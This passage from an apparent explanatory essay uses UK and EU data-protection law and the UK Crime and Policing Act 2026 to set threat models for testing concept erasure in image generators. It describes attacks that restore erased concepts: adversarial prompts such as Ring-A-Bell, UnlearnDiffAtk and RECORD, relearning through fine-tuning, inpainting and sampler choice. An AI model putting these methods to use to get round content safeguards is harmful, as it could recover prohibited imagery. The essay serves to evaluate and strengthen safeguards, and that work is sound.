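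The UK kept this wording when it left the EU. Its privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on it on 28 March 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *New ICO guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* tells organisations that they may ignore a purely theoretical chance of identification and that the risk doesn't have to be zero. (The ICO has had the guidance under review since a new data law passed in June 2025.)

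Under this standard, a unique record isn't automatically identifiable. The ICO's example is a table of six COVID-19 patients, only one of them in their twenties. If the table covers the first week of admissions in part of south London, when young patients were rare, a news report might reveal who that patient was. Without an outside source like that, the patient's age only distinguishes one row from the others.

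An educated guess doesn't count as identification, even if it is right. Ruggles and Van Riper made a similar point about the census attack, whose main results were not much better than guesswork.

### The motivated intruder

Cost and time are vague criteria, so the ICO asks organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder can use the internet, libraries, public records and AI chatbots, and may question people who know the target or advertise for information.

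In the basic description, the intruder has no specialist skills or equipment and commits no crime. But the ICO warns that an intruder may well use all three if the data are valuable enough, and it tells organisations to assume a more capable intruder for financial data or confidential files. Its examples of intruders include stalkers, estranged partners, journalists and researchers who want to show that an anonymisation method is weak, so an academic demonstration counts as a realistic threat.

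Organisations must also consider what an intruder might already know about the target, as a relative or colleague would. They need a reasonable basis for assuming such knowledge, not just a hypothetical possibility. The two sides in the argument over the Heritage Health Prize disagreed about what knowledge it was reasonable to assume, so this requirement would not have settled it.

The test is stricter for public releases, because data are almost impossible to retract once anyone can copy them. An organisation that shares data only with a defined group can take contracts and access controls into account, but it still has to plan for hackers and rogue employees.

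The ICO also expects organisations to repeat the assessment as circumstances change. In one of its examples, a public authority releases statistics about a programme's participants for three years and refuses to do so in the fourth. By then the programme has fewer participants, a prominent event has given people a motive to identify them, and more information about them is public. The refusal protects only the fourth year's figures, because the earlier ones have already been released.

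### A fixed list or an expert's opinion

US rules for health records let the data holder use either of two tests. Under Safe Harbor, the data holder must remove the listed identifiers and have no actual knowledge that someone could still identify a patient from what remains. This test doesn't require anyone to attempt an attack. Under expert determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the reasons. The rule doesn't set a numerical threshold for "very small", but the expert must consider what an anticipated recipient could do with the data and other reasonably available information.

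A fixed list is cheap, and every hospital can apply it the same way, but it doesn't change when attackers get better tools. An expert can allow for new tools, but experts can disagree widely, as El Emam's team and Narayanan did about the Heritage Health Prize records.

Concept erasure papers that report only the two or three usual attacks come close to testing against a fixed list. AdvUnlearn's church model would have done well against a list containing UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, but badly against RECORD, a later attack. An expert who studied how AdvUnlearn works might have noticed that it leaves the noise predictor unchanged and looked for a way around the text encoder.

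### The same data in different hands

In September 2025 the EU's highest court considered whether data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, began after a Spanish bank failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It then passed some of the comments to the advisory firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, which meant that connecting a comment to its author required additional information kept elsewhere.

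Several of the authors complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed. A lower court annulled that decision, and the EDPS appealed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that pseudonymised data aren't personal data "in all cases and for every person". Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, in which case the data are not personal for that recipient. *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*, by the law firm Kennedys, connects this to the means the recipient is reasonably likely to use to identify people. Chiara's case note, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (2025), describes the ruling as a relative approach to data protection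 law.

The SRB still lost the appeal. Its duty to tell people who would receive their comments arose when it collected them, and the court judged whether the authors were identifiable from the SRB's position at that time. What Deloitte could do with the comments later made no difference to that duty. The court sent the case back to the lower court for a new decision. (The ruling applies a regulation for EU bodies that defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.)

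### Matching the attacker to the release

None of these laws deals with concept erasure, so applying them to image generators is an inference. But they suggest a sensible way to choose a threat model. A developer can start from how it will release the model and ask what a motivated person could then do at reasonable cost.

| Release | What a user can change | Evidence a claim of erasure needs |
|---|---|---|
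| Hosted service | Prompts, and any pictures or settings the service accepts | Rewordings and adversarial prompts, with a realistic number of tries |
| Downloadable model | Prompts, embeddings, components and weights | Also learned embeddings found on the erased model, and relearning compared with a never-trained reference |
| Model meant for fine-tuning | The same, with changes to the weights as normal use | Also ordinary and adversarial prompts after fine-tuning on unrelated pictures |

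Most users of a hosted service can only enter text prompts, so learned embeddings and relearning attacks matter less. Testing with ordinary prompts still isn't enough, because attackers can craft more effective ones with few resources. Ring-A-Bell used only a public text encoder to more than double the rate at which a detector flagged ESD's images.

The number of users also matters. A test with no failures in 500 images is compatible with a true failure rate just under 0.6%. If users of a popular service request the erased concept 100,000 times, that rate would produce almost 600 images of it. But the company can watch for repeated attempts, block accounts and change the model when someone finds a prompt that works. The ICO counts this kind of control in an organisation's favour when it shares data with a limited group.

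Some hosted services let users do more than type a prompt. If users can upload a picture and have the model fill in part of it, the developer should run an inpainting test. If they can choose the sampler, the developer should test every option, since Lu and colleagues found that a common noisy sampler alone brought back some erased concepts. A service that lets customers fine-tune the model belongs in the table's last row, even if customers never receive the weights.

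The company also has to consider theft, because the ICO's warning about hackers and rogue employees applies to weights as much as to records. Someone who steals the model has all three levels of access.

**Downloadable models.** The developer of a downloadable model can rule out very few attacks, even among the strongest, as not "reasonably likely", so the middle standard is close to the worst case. UnlearnDiffAtk needed about half an hour per prompt, and Liu and Zhang's relearning attacks took only minutes on a consumer graphics card. Judged by cost, time and available technology, these are realistic means for any hobbyist with a suitable computer.

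It is fair to require that relearning an erased concept be no easier than teaching it to a reference model that was never trained on it. Until someone trains such a reference model at full size, a developer can report only how much time and how many images it takes to restore the concept.

*EDPS v SRB* suggests also considering what else the person holding the model has. If a developer erases a concept from a public model such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, everyone can still get the original, much as the SRB could still identify who wrote the comments. If the developer has never released the original, users are closer to Deloitte's position, and attacks that need the original aren't realistic unless it leaks.

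A weaker claim needs less evidence. A developer may only want to stop users from getting an artist's style by typing the artist's name, which is what ESD-x does. Tests with ordinary prompts can support that claim even for a public model, provided the developer doesn't describe the result as removal.

When a developer expects customers to fine-tune a model, a test that leaves the weights unchanged doesn't cover normal use. In Li and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on four photographs of a dog was enough to bring guns back, so a customer could undo the erasure without meaning to. The test should include customisation methods that the erasure method didn't prepare for, because ResAlign held up well against some of these and less well against others.

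How much effort to assume from an attacker also depends on the concept, just as the ICO assumes a stronger intruder for more valuable data. Hardly anyone will spend an evening searching for a prompt that brings back an erased garbage truck, but some people will spend far longer trying to get explicit pictures of a real person. A developer erasing that kind of content should therefore run longer searches with more varied attacks than most papers on erasing objects report.

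### When the test itself may be a crime

Some of the content that most needs this kind of testing is illegal to create or possess. Measuring an attack success rate for child sexual abuse material would mean generating that material. Several attacks also start from example pictures, which a tester can't lawfully keep for this purpose.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, says in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that a tester in the UK could commit an offence just by inadvertently creating such an image. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or faced significant legal risk, so they couldn't verify whether their safeguards worked.

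On 12 November 2025, in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK Government announced a change to a bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test models. The bill already contained a narrower power for child sexual abuse material. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that the new version also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The government promised an expert group to help design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

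The bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 covers tests of whether a technology "may be used to create" prohibited material, which seems broad enough to include attacks on an erased model as well as ordinary prompts. The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only allows the Secretary of State to create the defence for testers through regulations, which Parliament has to approve. Without those regulations, testers face much the same legal risk as they did before the announcement.

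The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, and make breaching the conditions punishable by a fine. They can also give authorised testers a defence, but section 111 doesn't require anyone to test a model.

Relearning attacks raise a further legal problem because the Act creates a new offence of making or adapting an image generator for use in creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. As of August 2026, the Act's text showed that the offence was not yet in force. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on these measures, describes the offence as aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not at AI developers. But a tester who trained an erased model until it produced such images would be doing something very close to what the offence describes. An existing exception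 for preventing or investigating crime might apply. The testing regulations can also cover the new offence, so ministers could explicitly authorise this kind of test.

Without authorisation, a developer can test the same erasure method on lawful concepts, but the results may not apply to unlawful ones. In the 2023 tests, ESD nearly eliminated French horns from the generated images but left most of the churches. The developer can also report what it excluded from the training data. This is evidence about what the model learned, but it doesn't measure what the model can produce.

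Even with regulations in place, only a few organisations will be able to run these tests, and they can't publish the images for others to check. These limits are a reasonable way to keep the material contained, but they reduce outside scrutiny, which has mattered in erasure research. The high success rate against AdvUnlearn came from outsiders who downloaded its models and wrote a better attack. An authorised body would have to bring in outside attackers, or a low attack success rate might reflect only the methods its own staff know.
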